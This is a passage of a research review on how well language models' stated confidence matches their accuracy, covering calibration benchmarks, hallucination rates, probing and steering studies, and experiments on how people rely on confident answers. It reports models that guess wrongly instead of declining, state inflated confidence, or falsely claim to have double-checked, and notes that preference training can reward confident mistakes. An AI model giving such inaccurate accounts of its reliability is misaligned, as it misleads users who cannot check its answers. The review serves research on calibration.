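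This difference is impressive, but LifeEval may exaggerate it. A model can tell from the question that a 1-year margin is harder than a 20-year one, and if it knows the life tables, it can calculate the right confidence. But nothing in a question about a drug dose shows whether the model has misremembered the answer. The researchers accept that the task is unusual and that models may have seen the tables in training. ConfidenceBench offers some support for the difference on other kinds of question. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort and 0.117 at the standard level, with no further improvement at high effort.

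How much the hard-easy effect matters depends on the decision. Suppose a mistake would hurt a user five times as much as a success would help, so the user needs better than an 83% chance of success to act. The models' 24-point error on the 1-year margin does this user no harm, because the stated 34% and the true 10% are both too low to act on. The smaller error on the 20-year margin does cause harm, because the stated 81% leads the user not to act when the true chance is 92%. Acting would have gained the user, on average, about half the benefit of one success.

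The models in both studies are now out of date. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were among the newest in ConfidenceBench, and the newest in the Berkeley study were from 2025. Developers have since released GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, among others. The studies' results are probably a better guide to what affects calibration than to how well calibrated these newer models are.

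### Guessing instead of abstaining

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) runs AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge and hallucination that measures how often a model guesses when it does not know. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of questions the model answers wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it fails to answer correctly.

The rate matters a great deal to a user who can't check. If a model has accuracy *a* and hallucination rate *h*, the share of its answers that are right when it does answer is

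*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*).

The website Live in the Future reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answers 57% of questions correctly, and that it gives a wrong answer to 86% of the rest instead of declining. Out of 100 questions, it would get 57 right and 37 wrong and decline 6, so only 61% of the answers it gave would be right. A model with the same accuracy that gave wrong answers to only 4% of the rest would get about 2 wrong and decline 41, and 97% of its answers would be right. Users of that model would get a useful sign of its reliability without asking for one, because it would decline most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

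A low hallucination rate still doesn't show that a model's stated percentages are accurate, because the rate measures behaviour, not stated confidence. Whether a model answers depends on its confidence and on how much confidence it requires before answering. One model may state an accurate 20% for a guess and make the guess anyway, which would raise its hallucination rate but not worsen its calibration. Another can keep its rate low by declining most hard questions, yet state 99% confidence in everything else.

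A low rate can also come from excessive caution. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero but be useless, and the rate doesn't count right answers that a model could have given but didn't. The test's overall score does reflect how much a model knows, but a model can raise it by knowing more without guessing any less. Claude Fable 5 took the lead on that score in June 2026, which Artificial Analysis attributed mainly to its higher accuracy.

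### Long tasks and professional work

People increasingly ask models to carry out whole tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and want to know beforehand whether the attempt will succeed. Good calibration on single questions isn't enough to predict this. If a task has 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of success, and any mistake ruins the result, the whole task has a 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, chance of success. To reach 95% for the whole task, each step would need a chance of about 99.7%. A model that can find and fix its own mistakes will do better, but its confidence must then account for how well it corrects them.

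Success rates also vary widely between kinds of task. On Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* page, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scores 99.1% on a set of software tasks from public code collections and 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real paid jobs. If it stated 90% confidence before every task, it would be underconfident by 9 points on the first set and overconfident by 72 on the second. A user with a new kind of task would have little idea which score was closer to the success rate on that task.

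Another of Scale's tests, HiL-Bench, measures whether an agent notices that it lacks information and asks for it. Muse Wonder 1.0 has the best score, 79.7, and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3. Noticing missing information is part of an agent knowing when it is likely to fail, and asking a good question may prevent the failure. But asking, like abstaining, is a behaviour rather than a statement of confidence, and an agent could ask all the right questions and still overestimate its chance of finishing the job.

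Tests of general knowledge are also weak evidence of how accurate a model's stated confidence is in medicine or law. The law school admission questions in the Berkeley study are logic puzzles that require no legal knowledge, and only 86 of them remained after the researchers limited the comparison to questions that every model answered. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a clinical test by Testoni and Calixto as evidence that calibration varies significantly between domains.

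Scale also tests professional reasoning, and the best model scores 61.6 in legal practice and 59.5 in finance. These scores measure the quality of the work, not the accuracy of stated confidence. If they mean that such work is hard for models, the hard-easy effect suggests that models will be overconfident in it. That is only a prediction, and a lawyer deciding whether to rely on a model would need to see it tested on legal questions.

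### How much error a user can tolerate

Suppose a model states 98% confidence in an answer, but the answer's real chance of being right is lower by the typical error in one of these tests. The last column of the table gives the largest loss from a mistake, as a multiple of the gain from a success, at which acting on the answer would still be worthwhile.

| Test and models | Typical error | Real chance behind a stated 98% | Highest tolerable cost of a mistake |
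|---|---|---|---|
| LifeEval, reasoning models | 4 points | 94% | 16 |
| ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 points | 91% | 10 |
| LifeEval, chat models | 15 points | 83% | 5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, second place | 20 points | 78% | 3.5 |
| ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34 points | 64% | 1.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, first place | 39 points | 59% | 1.4 |

The calculation is rough because it assumes that the error at 98% equals the average error and is always toward overconfidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question in ConfidenceBench, so the estimates in its row are probably too pessimistic. Those for Humanity's Last Exam are probably a little too pessimistic as well, because that test's measure gives extra weight to large gaps.

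Even so, the third premise looks false for some uses. On short questions with definite answers, the best models' percentages are accurate enough for decisions in which a mistake does a few times as much harm as a success does good, such as which of several answers to look into first. On questions at the limit of expert knowledge, they are not accurate enough unless the harm is only slightly greater than the good. When the harm is 20 times the good, even the results in the top row of the table are not accurate enough, and a user would need a test on questions much like their own before acting on a stated 98%.

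## What a stated confidence measures inside the model

Knowing what a stated confidence reflects makes it easier to judge whether a test result will carry over to new questions. A model's "90%" may be an estimate of its chance of being right, a sign of how likely the model is to keep its answer when challenged, or just the figure that usually follows that kind of answer. All three could give similar scores on one test and different scores on the next.

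A stated confidence can also match the model's own uncertainty and still be wrong about the world. Liu and Cohan use the term "faithful calibration" for agreement between expressed and internal confidence, and they measure internal confidence by how often the model's sampled answers agree. A model that gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples and states 99% confidence is faithful but badly mistaken. A model whose samples split evenly between two answers misreports its uncertainty if it states 99%, even if its answer is right.

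### Stated confidence and the decision to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, by Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind (June 2026), is the most direct test of what a model's stated confidence reflects. Kumaran adapted the design from experiments in which a rat smells a mixture of odours and goes left or right according to which is stronger. The rat then either waits for a delayed reward or leaves and starts a new trial.

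In the first phase of Kumaran's version, the model answers a question. In a separate call, it sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be right, using one of ten phrases or a number from 0 to 100. Nothing in this phase mentions abstaining. In the second phase, the model sees its answer again and chooses between A, which shows the answer to an imaginary user, and B, which replaces it with "I don't know". The prompt includes a warning that some questions have no correct option and that it is "better to be safe than sorry". For comparison, Kumaran also recorded the token probability of the chosen option, corrected for overconfidence using a separate set of questions.

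Each confidence measure can then predict two things: whether the answer was right, and whether the model later abstained. Kumaran compares them with what he calls the decision-truth gap:

decision-truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness.

A positive gap means the measure predicts the model's behavior better than it predicts whether the model is right. The table gives the AUROCs for four models that answered multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA questions without writing out any reasoning.

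| Model | Confidence in words: correctness | Confidence in words: abstention | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Gemma 4's stated confidence hardly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, but it predicted fairly well which answers the model would later withhold. Across these questions and a harder set with ten options, the median gap between the two was +0.13 for confidence in words and +0.02 for token probability. For confidence in numbers it was +0.20, excluding one case in which Gemma 4 almost always answered 100. The contrast between stated confidence and token probability isn't uniform, since GPT-4o's gap on SimpleQA was about as large for token probability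 as for words.

Stated confidence can be purely an estimate of being right and still produce a positive gap. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 90% on half its answers and 60% on the other half, and abstains whenever it states 60%. Its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, so the AUROC for abstention is 1. But a few of the 90% answers are wrong and most of the 60% answers are right, so the AUROC for correctness is only 0.70. The gap of 0.30 is larger than any in the table.

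Kumaran's main analysis tries to solve this problem. He treats token probability as the best available measure of the model's evidence for its answer, fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from it, and subtracts the prediction from stated confidence. He argues that if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of being right, the remainder would be noise and would predict nothing. But the remainder predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, though not correctness, with a median of 0.49. The reverse subtraction, which leaves the part of token probability that stated confidence doesn't share, gave 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for abstention. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence has a component tied to the model's later decision and independent of whether the answer is correct.

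This argument works only if the noise affects the report and not the decision. Suppose the model makes an imperfect estimate of its chance of being right, and uses it both to state its confidence and to decide whether to commit. The same errors will then affect both the report and the decision, and the remainder will predict abstention but not correctness, as Kumaran found. Similarly, someone who wrongly thinks they know a lot about geography will state high confidence in their answers and bet on them, but their stated confidence is still an estimate of being right.

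In several cases the remainder's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5, meaning that answers with a smaller remainder were right more often. Kumaran counts this as strong evidence against the simple estimate, but the subtraction itself can produce it. When Gemma 4 gave the number 100 almost every time, its reports had an AUROC for correctness of 0.50, as expected of a constant. After the subtraction, the AUROC was 0.22, because subtracting token probability from a constant ranks the answers in reverse order of token probability. The same effect should also lower the scores for abstention, so it is more impressive that they stayed above 0.5. Stated confidence also added very little information about correctness beyond token probability in an analysis that avoided this problem by putting all the measures into one statistical model.

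The study is therefore good evidence that, in these four models, token probability is a better guide than stated confidence to whether an answer is right, and that many of the errors in stated confidence also appear in the model's later decisions. It doesn't settle whether stated confidence reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer or a poor estimate of being right. Either way, a user who sees a model state high confidence and then stand by its answer shouldn't count these as two independent signs that the answer is right.

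### Reasoning models and the inside of Gemma 4

Kumaran repeated the test with four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, on four sets of questions, one of them from Humanity's Last Exam. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16. Subtracting token probability is less informative here because a reasoning model has often settled on its answer before it writes the final token, so that token's probability can be close to 100% however uncertain the reasoning was. Stated confidence was the better guide to correctness in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare the two, so the advantage of token probability doesn't carry over to reasoning models.

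For the two Gemma models, Kumaran could also examine activations, the long lists of numbers that the network computes for each piece of text. A probe is a simple formula, fitted to examples, that predicts something from these numbers. Kumaran took Gemma 4's activations from just after its answer, before the model had seen the prompt about abstaining. One probe predicted the model's later decision about abstaining with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted the answer's correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Activations from the end of the question, before there was an answer, predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.68.

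Some of this difference is expected. The network computes the decision, so its activations probably contain much of what determines it. Whether an answer is right also depends on the world, and no probe can recover a fact the model never learned. Stronger evidence for Kumaran's reading is that the decision probe's output fell into two separate clusters. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the answers, and Gemma 4 later abstained on 15.3%. This looks more like a choice already made than a graded estimate.

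To test whether this internal state affects the decision, Kumaran then used steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs. He took the difference between the average activations for the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest. He removed the part it shared with a similar pattern for token probability, and added the rest while Gemma 4 was deciding whether to commit. On 200 other questions, steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 seldom abstained anyway.

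So something specific to stated confidence can influence the decision to abstain. But the pattern specific to token probability also changed the abstention rate, and the result comes from a single model. In Gemma 3, the two patterns were too similar to separate. Kumaran claims that the stated confidence and the decision draw on the same internal state. The experiment does not show that stating a high number causes the model to commit to an answer.

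He also leaves open how training produces this state, and whether a model trained to report calibrated confidence would differ. Training can change what stated confidence tracks. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an exploratory experiment in which training the small model Gemma 3 4B raised the AUROC of its stated confidence for correctness from 0.55 to 0.77. A decision-truth gap could well remain after such training, since even the perfectly calibrated model in the example above has one.

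Better calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's stated confidence depends on its reasoning for a particular answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of the written reasoning of a model that handles images and text. The model's confidence in what it had seen barely changed in 64–73% of cases. After training for calibration, that share rose to 70–79%.

### Internal signals of accuracy

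Some models contain better information about their accuracy than they report. Before training, Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence was close to useless, but Cacioli could predict correctness from its activations with an AUROC of about 0.8. Two other studies from 2026 try to explain why models don't use such information in their stated confidence.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three families of small models, fitting one probe to how often a model gets a question right and another to the confidence it states. In a Qwen model, the accuracy probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the real success rate, although the prompt never mentioned confidence. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, and the cosine of the angle between them stayed below 0.04, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. Miao and Ungar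 conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but fails to use it when it states its confidence.

The low cosine is weaker evidence than it seems that the probes measure different things. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are close to perpendicular. Perpendicular probes can also give correlated predictions if the activations tend to vary along both directions at once. The same caution applies to Kumaran's finding that Gemma 4's probes for correctness and for the decision were nearly perpendicular.

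In a second comparison, which is harder to dismiss, Miao and Ungar measured how the model's average activations differed between high and low confidence, and between high and low accuracy. When the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, the two differences were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, meaning that the activity associated with high stated confidence was partly associated with low accuracy. This may not hold for larger models, since Meyer and colleagues found that confidence stated along with the answer separated right answers from wrong ones very well in DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.

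Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of the network that raise stated confidence. They took questions that two very small models had answered wrongly, and replaced the wrong answer with the right one before asking for confidence. In some cases confidence fell sharply when it should have risen. They compared the network's activity in the two versions of these cases and traced the excess confidence to less than 0.6% of the network's connections. Cutting these connections removed about three-quarters of the preference for high numbers over low ones. Further checks suggested that these connections respond to the answer the model has given, largely regardless of whether it is right.

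Steering against the circuit greatly improved calibration. On one set of factual questions, it cut a Llama model's ECE from 0.570 to 0.063, and stronger steering cut it to 0.020. But the stronger steering worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Since the answers hadn't changed, the confidence reports must have lost resolution, which made them less useful for choosing between answers.

Not every model has hidden information of this kind. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined a model that forecasts news events, and found that a probe and stated confidence separated right forecasts from wrong ones equally well, with AUROCs of about 0.76. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. But fitting a probe requires known outcomes, which can also be used to correct the stated confidence. The probe stayed better calibrated on questions from two other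 news sources, where a correction fitted to the first source might have failed.

When the internal signal is much better than the stated confidence, a developer could show users that signal instead. Users who see only the text can't obtain it themselves.

### Whether models have degrees of belief

Calling the stated number an estimate, even a poor one, suggests that the model has something like a degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether researchers are justified in attributing credences to models at all. They defend three claims:

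1. Researchers generally mean these attributions literally. Many of them want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, and they point out that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model might have a confidence of its own that differs from the one it states.
2. It is plausible that models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive.
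3. Even if models do have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may not work. The figures that researchers attribute to models could then be generally false.

Kumaran's data give some support to the third claim. The rank correlation between confidence stated in words and token probability was only 0.17 to 0.39, depending on the model and the questions. Two good measures of the same credence should correlate more strongly.

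*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides newer evidence on the second claim. It starts from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it predicts its behaviour well enough. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, such as patients who might have kidney disease, with 16 prompts about each case. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision, including bets at stated odds. They used some of a model's replies about a case to infer a single number, its supposed degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other replies.

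For the most capable models, the predictions ordered the other replies correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. Inferring two numbers per case instead of one did not improve the predictions. The probabilities these models stated were also fairly good measures of the inferred belief. Weaker models were much less predictable.

These results make it more plausible that a capable model's reported confidence and its decision come from the same estimate, which may be mistaken. A degree of belief, unlike a readiness to commit, would explain why a model accepts a bet at some odds and refuses it at others. But Smolin and Wilder asked about patients, games and experiments, not about whether the model's own answers were right, so a model with coherent beliefs about a patient's kidneys might still be a poor judge of its own answers.

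Some critics object to the word "belief" because a model may not have beliefs in the way that people do. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026) recounts a speaker's reply that people's beliefs aren't clearly defined or consistent either, and that the answers researchers get depend on how they ask. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects model beliefs only because models are inconsistent, but it isn't evidence that models have beliefs.

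### Measurement and testimony

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that researchers make a category error when they judge stated confidence by its calibration. On this view, calibration suits measurements such as token probabilities, but "I'm 95% sure" is testimony, which should be judged by the reasons behind it and by whether it changes in response to reasons to doubt the claim or the evidence for it.

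The paper illustrates this with a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 images. The researchers added noise to the images or covered parts of them, and challenged the model's answers in text, sometimes with no real argument. The model gave specific reasons based on what was in the image, but when the damage was mild, its stated confidence stayed near the maximum even as the evidence it cited grew weaker. Thirty images are too few to show how common this is. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that older models also responded unevenly to evidence. Their confidence was high when the prompt included true, relevant evidence, as Bayesian theory would predict, but did not follow the theory with other kinds of evidence.

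"Category error" seems too strong. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is communicating with people and can be asked for reasons, yet meteorologists have long scored such forecasts against the weather. Testers could also find the failure with damaged images by measuring calibration separately for clear and damaged images, though the paper is right that a single score for all of them could hide it.

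A simpler reply to both disputes is that, if the aim is to have calibrated figures, a user can rely on any observable signal that predicts accuracy, whether or not it reflects a credence. Keeling and Street describe this position, although they don't think it captures what most researchers mean.

The reply is correct for questions like the ones in the model's track record, but what the number reflects matters when conditions change. An estimate that responds to evidence should fall when the evidence is poor, even in a situation nobody has tested. A number that reflects readiness to commit could rise or fall with anything that makes the model answer more boldly or cautiously, even if the accuracy of its answers stays the same.

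Readiness to commit can change greatly with the wording of a prompt. When Kumaran removed the cautionary sentences from the second-phase prompt, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, although its answers were the same. The model had stated its confidence before seeing that prompt, so this result doesn't show whether its stated confidence would have changed too. But an instruction at the start of a conversation to be careful or decisive might well affect both. Testers should therefore vary the instructions and the quality of the evidence as well as the questions. A record based on typed drug names doesn't show whether stated confidence is still accurate when a patient uploads a blurred photograph of the label.

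## How people use stated confidence

An accurate confidence report helps users only if they read it correctly and act on it. A patient might see 58% beside an answer about a dose, mistake that for a good score and follow the answer. Experiments on users point to three separate problems: some reports are wrong, users misread some accurate ones, and some users read a report correctly but then skip checks they would otherwise have made.

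### Confident wording on doubtful answers

Users who never ask for a confidence figure have to judge an answer from its text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people do this. In one experiment, 122 Americans each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, along with the model's explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' token probabilities, which participants didn't see, had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates had AUROCs of about 0.6, only slightly better than chance.

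Participants also overestimated how often the models were right, but the choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers picked questions so that the models' confidence ranged fairly evenly from low to high, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Participants who expected better weren't necessarily wrong about chatbots in general. The choice of questions less easily explains the low AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates.

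For another 179 participants, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of the token probability. Participants gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident. The researchers then kept only the estimates for which the wording matched the token probability, to simulate a model that hedged accurately. These estimates were better calibrated than those in the first experiment and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. So people can use accurate hedges, at least ones this plain, although no participant used a model that hedged accurately throughout.

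People also respond to confident wording when it is misplaced. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, both in that language and in English. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening phrase of a reply, such as "I think it's...", then chose between relying on the reply and looking up the answer. They relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. In a separate test on exam questions, between 11% and 16% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers in these languages were wrong, compared with 38% to 77% for the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

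The paper multiplies the two rates to get an "overreliance risk", which is 7% to 12% for GPT-4o and 25% to 55% for the Llama model. Nobody observed these figures directly, and the two rates come from different questions. "Overreliance" also seems too strong a word for GPT-4o. Its strongly worded English answers were right 89% of the time, which makes them worth acting on unless a mistake does more than about eight times as much harm as a success does good. The Llama model's strongly worded Japanese answers were right only 30% of the time, so they wouldn't be worth acting on even if a mistake did half as much harm as a success did good. But participants who saw only an opening phrase couldn't tell a good model from a bad one.

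The obvious remedy is to make the reports accurate, but experience with a model's answers can also help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which stated confidence influenced what people believed about an AI system's answers, but observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether people accepted them. Warren, Eser and colleagues found a similar pattern in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). They showed each of 5,151 American adults a chatbot answer, in most cases with a display of confidence or sources. The displays had small effects on people's impressions of the chatbot, and these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. A user who can't check an answer may never learn whether it was right, and so may never correct a false impression.

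### What readers take confidence to mean

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a percentage would mean. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already "double-checked", a false claim that also appeared in ChatGPT's reply to Schwartz. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

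These readings can lead to different decisions. If the stakes require a 95% chance of being right, someone who takes "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance won't act on the answer, but someone who thinks it means the system has verified the answer might.

The interviewees wanted explanations of where the figures came from, but there is little evidence that such explanations help. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining an AI system's uncertainty changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the system. High system certainty raised their confidence by only about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. These ratings don't show whether the explanation corrected anyone's idea of what the certainty meant.

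The effect of a hedge depends on its wording and on the language. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, cite an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more effectively than an impersonal statement of uncertainty. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, however, summarizes earlier work in which hedging made people less likely to accept answers but no more accurate. In the study by Rathi and colleagues, GPT-4o used weak expressions such as "I think" in 59% of its Japanese answers and about 4% of its English ones, but bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. They may be interpreting the hedges correctly, because a hedge is weaker evidence of doubt in a language whose speakers hedge routinely. A developer therefore can't count hedges to judge how well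 users are protected.

Readers also treat other features of an answer as signs that it is right. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised people's estimates of how likely an answer was to be right, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which citations increased trust even when they were random.

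*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and sources in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with the help of prepared AI answers, half of which were wrong. The last two columns of the table give the share of questions that participants would get right with a model of the stated accuracy, if they behaved the same way with any model.

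| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' accuracy if the model is right 50% of the time | Participants' accuracy if the model is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |
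| (Accepting every answer) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 90% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, while sources alone made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Sources alone look best in the experiment, but with a model that is right more than about 57% of the time, people would do better with both explanations and sources. With a model that is right 90% of the time, they would do better still by accepting every answer. Rejecting right answers can thus cause more mistakes than accepting wrong ones. The experiment probably exaggerates this effect, because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so participants' hunches tended to mislead them.

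Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million, or about half. Participants agreed with these answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. Most people missed or ignored the contradictions, so pointing them out might help. But with only three such questions, some of the difference in agreement may come from the questions themselves.

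*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that seeing an AI model's explanations helped people answer logic questions much more than seeing its probabilities did. Eighty people answered questions from the US law school admission test with answers from ChatGPT-5, which the researchers had selected so that 60% were right. Participants who saw the model's explanations corrected 47.5% of its errors, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answers. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for answers alone and 47.0% for participants who saw the model's probabilities instead of explanations. In a similar experiment with visual puzzles, explanations didn't help.

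Each condition had only 20 people, but the difference on logic questions is large. It probably arises because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the explanation, while a reader of the Brazil answer has to trust the population figures. If so, explanations help least when the user can't check the facts in them.

### Reports that take the place of checking

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether showing uncertainty in more detail makes people more careful. They gave 192 people, 48 in each condition, eight hard medical questions with answers from a small version of GPT-4o. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Some participants saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, others saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and others saw the answer with its less probable words shaded red. Everyone could follow links or search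 the web before choosing yes or no.

| Uncertainty display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading the doubtful words raised overall agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, even though the shading was meant to show where the model was unsure. Readers may have taken the unshaded words as more certain than they were. The single score made people less confident in their own answers but did not significantly change how often they agreed with the model.

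The step-by-step diagram reduced checking. The share of answers for which people searched the web fell from 34% to 25%, and clicks on links fell from 56% to 32%, although the paper's other figures for link clicks don't fit the 32%. The researchers see a risk that people will use the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. The search figures can also be read more favourably, because people with the diagram searched for 16% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones. They seem to have cut back on searching mostly when the answer was right, as a good report of confidence should lead people to do. But they accepted as many wrong answers as people with no display, so the extra searching on wrong answers didn't help them find more errors.

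The lack of any gain in accuracy is weaker evidence against uncertainty displays than it may seem, because participants had to answer every question. In the opening example, the confidence report helped only by letting the reader leave doubtful answers alone. Steyvers and colleagues also found no gain in accuracy. When the wording matched the model's confidence, people could better tell which answers were doubtful, but they had no better answers to give. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. An experiment that let people decline to act, and penalized them for mistakes, would better test how much a confidence report helps someone who can't check the answer.

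People may also need help turning a confidence figure into a decision. In the visual-puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people who saw the model's probabilities got 60.5% of the puzzles right. The researchers later devised a simple rule that accepted the model's answer when its highest probability was far enough above the next highest, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. On the same data, this rule would have raised accuracy to 69.5%. It may do less well on new puzzles because they devised it after the experiment, but the result suggests that people missed useful information in the probabilities. Users could do something similar by deciding, before they see an answer, how much confidence the stakes require.

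### Paid participants and everyday users

How often people check depends heavily on the setting. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT and opened a source about 64% of the time when it gave any. In the online experiment, the figure was 26%, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. Villavicencio and colleagues put a search panel beside each answer and recruited people with degrees, both of which probably increased checking.

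Records of ordinary conversations avoid some of these problems. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chats. Users who replied to a chatbot's checkable claim questioned or disputed it 28.7% of the time. Hedged answers were only slightly more likely to lead to a question. The records don't show whether users opened a link or looked elsewhere, and in many of the recorded questions, such as "Are you sure?", users were only asking the same chatbot again.

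Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. About 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, but asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common methods. Clark and colleagues describe users who do want models to express uncertainty. These users copy instructions for this from online communities, usually without evidence that the instructions work.

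The direction of some effects probably carries over to daily use. Plain hedges lower people's estimates and long explanations raise them, and neither effect seems to depend on participants being paid. The rates of agreement are much less likely to carry over, because participants used models set up to be wrong on about half of the questions, mostly got no feedback, and faced little or no consequence for mistakes. Someone whose chatbot has been right for months may stop reading its hedges, while a patient with a real prescription may check more than any participant did. Warren and colleagues found that people were sceptical of medical answers whichever display they saw, even when the only thing at stake was a rating.

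## What training by feedback does to answers and confidence

People tend to believe confident answers even when the confidence is misplaced, and people supply many of the scores that developers use to train models. Training may therefore teach a model to sound surer than it should. Wording doesn't affect an automatic checker's scores, but under the usual scoring a model does best if it never says "I don't know".

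### Two ways of scoring answers

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes training from human preferences as three steps. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers. Next, human raters compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The reward model then supplies the scores for the rest of training.

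Reward models usually rest on a simple formula. If one answer's score exceeds another's by *d*, the chance that a rater prefers it is

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

The formula has no term for truth, so truth affects the scores only when raters notice mistakes. Suppose that raters who can't tell whether an answer is right prefer a confident version to a hedged one 70% of the time, and that raters who spot a mistake always prefer the hedged version. When the answer is wrong, the confident version will still win most comparisons unless raters spot more than about 29% of the mistakes. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that training can favour confident mistakes even if every rater cares more about accuracy than about confidence.

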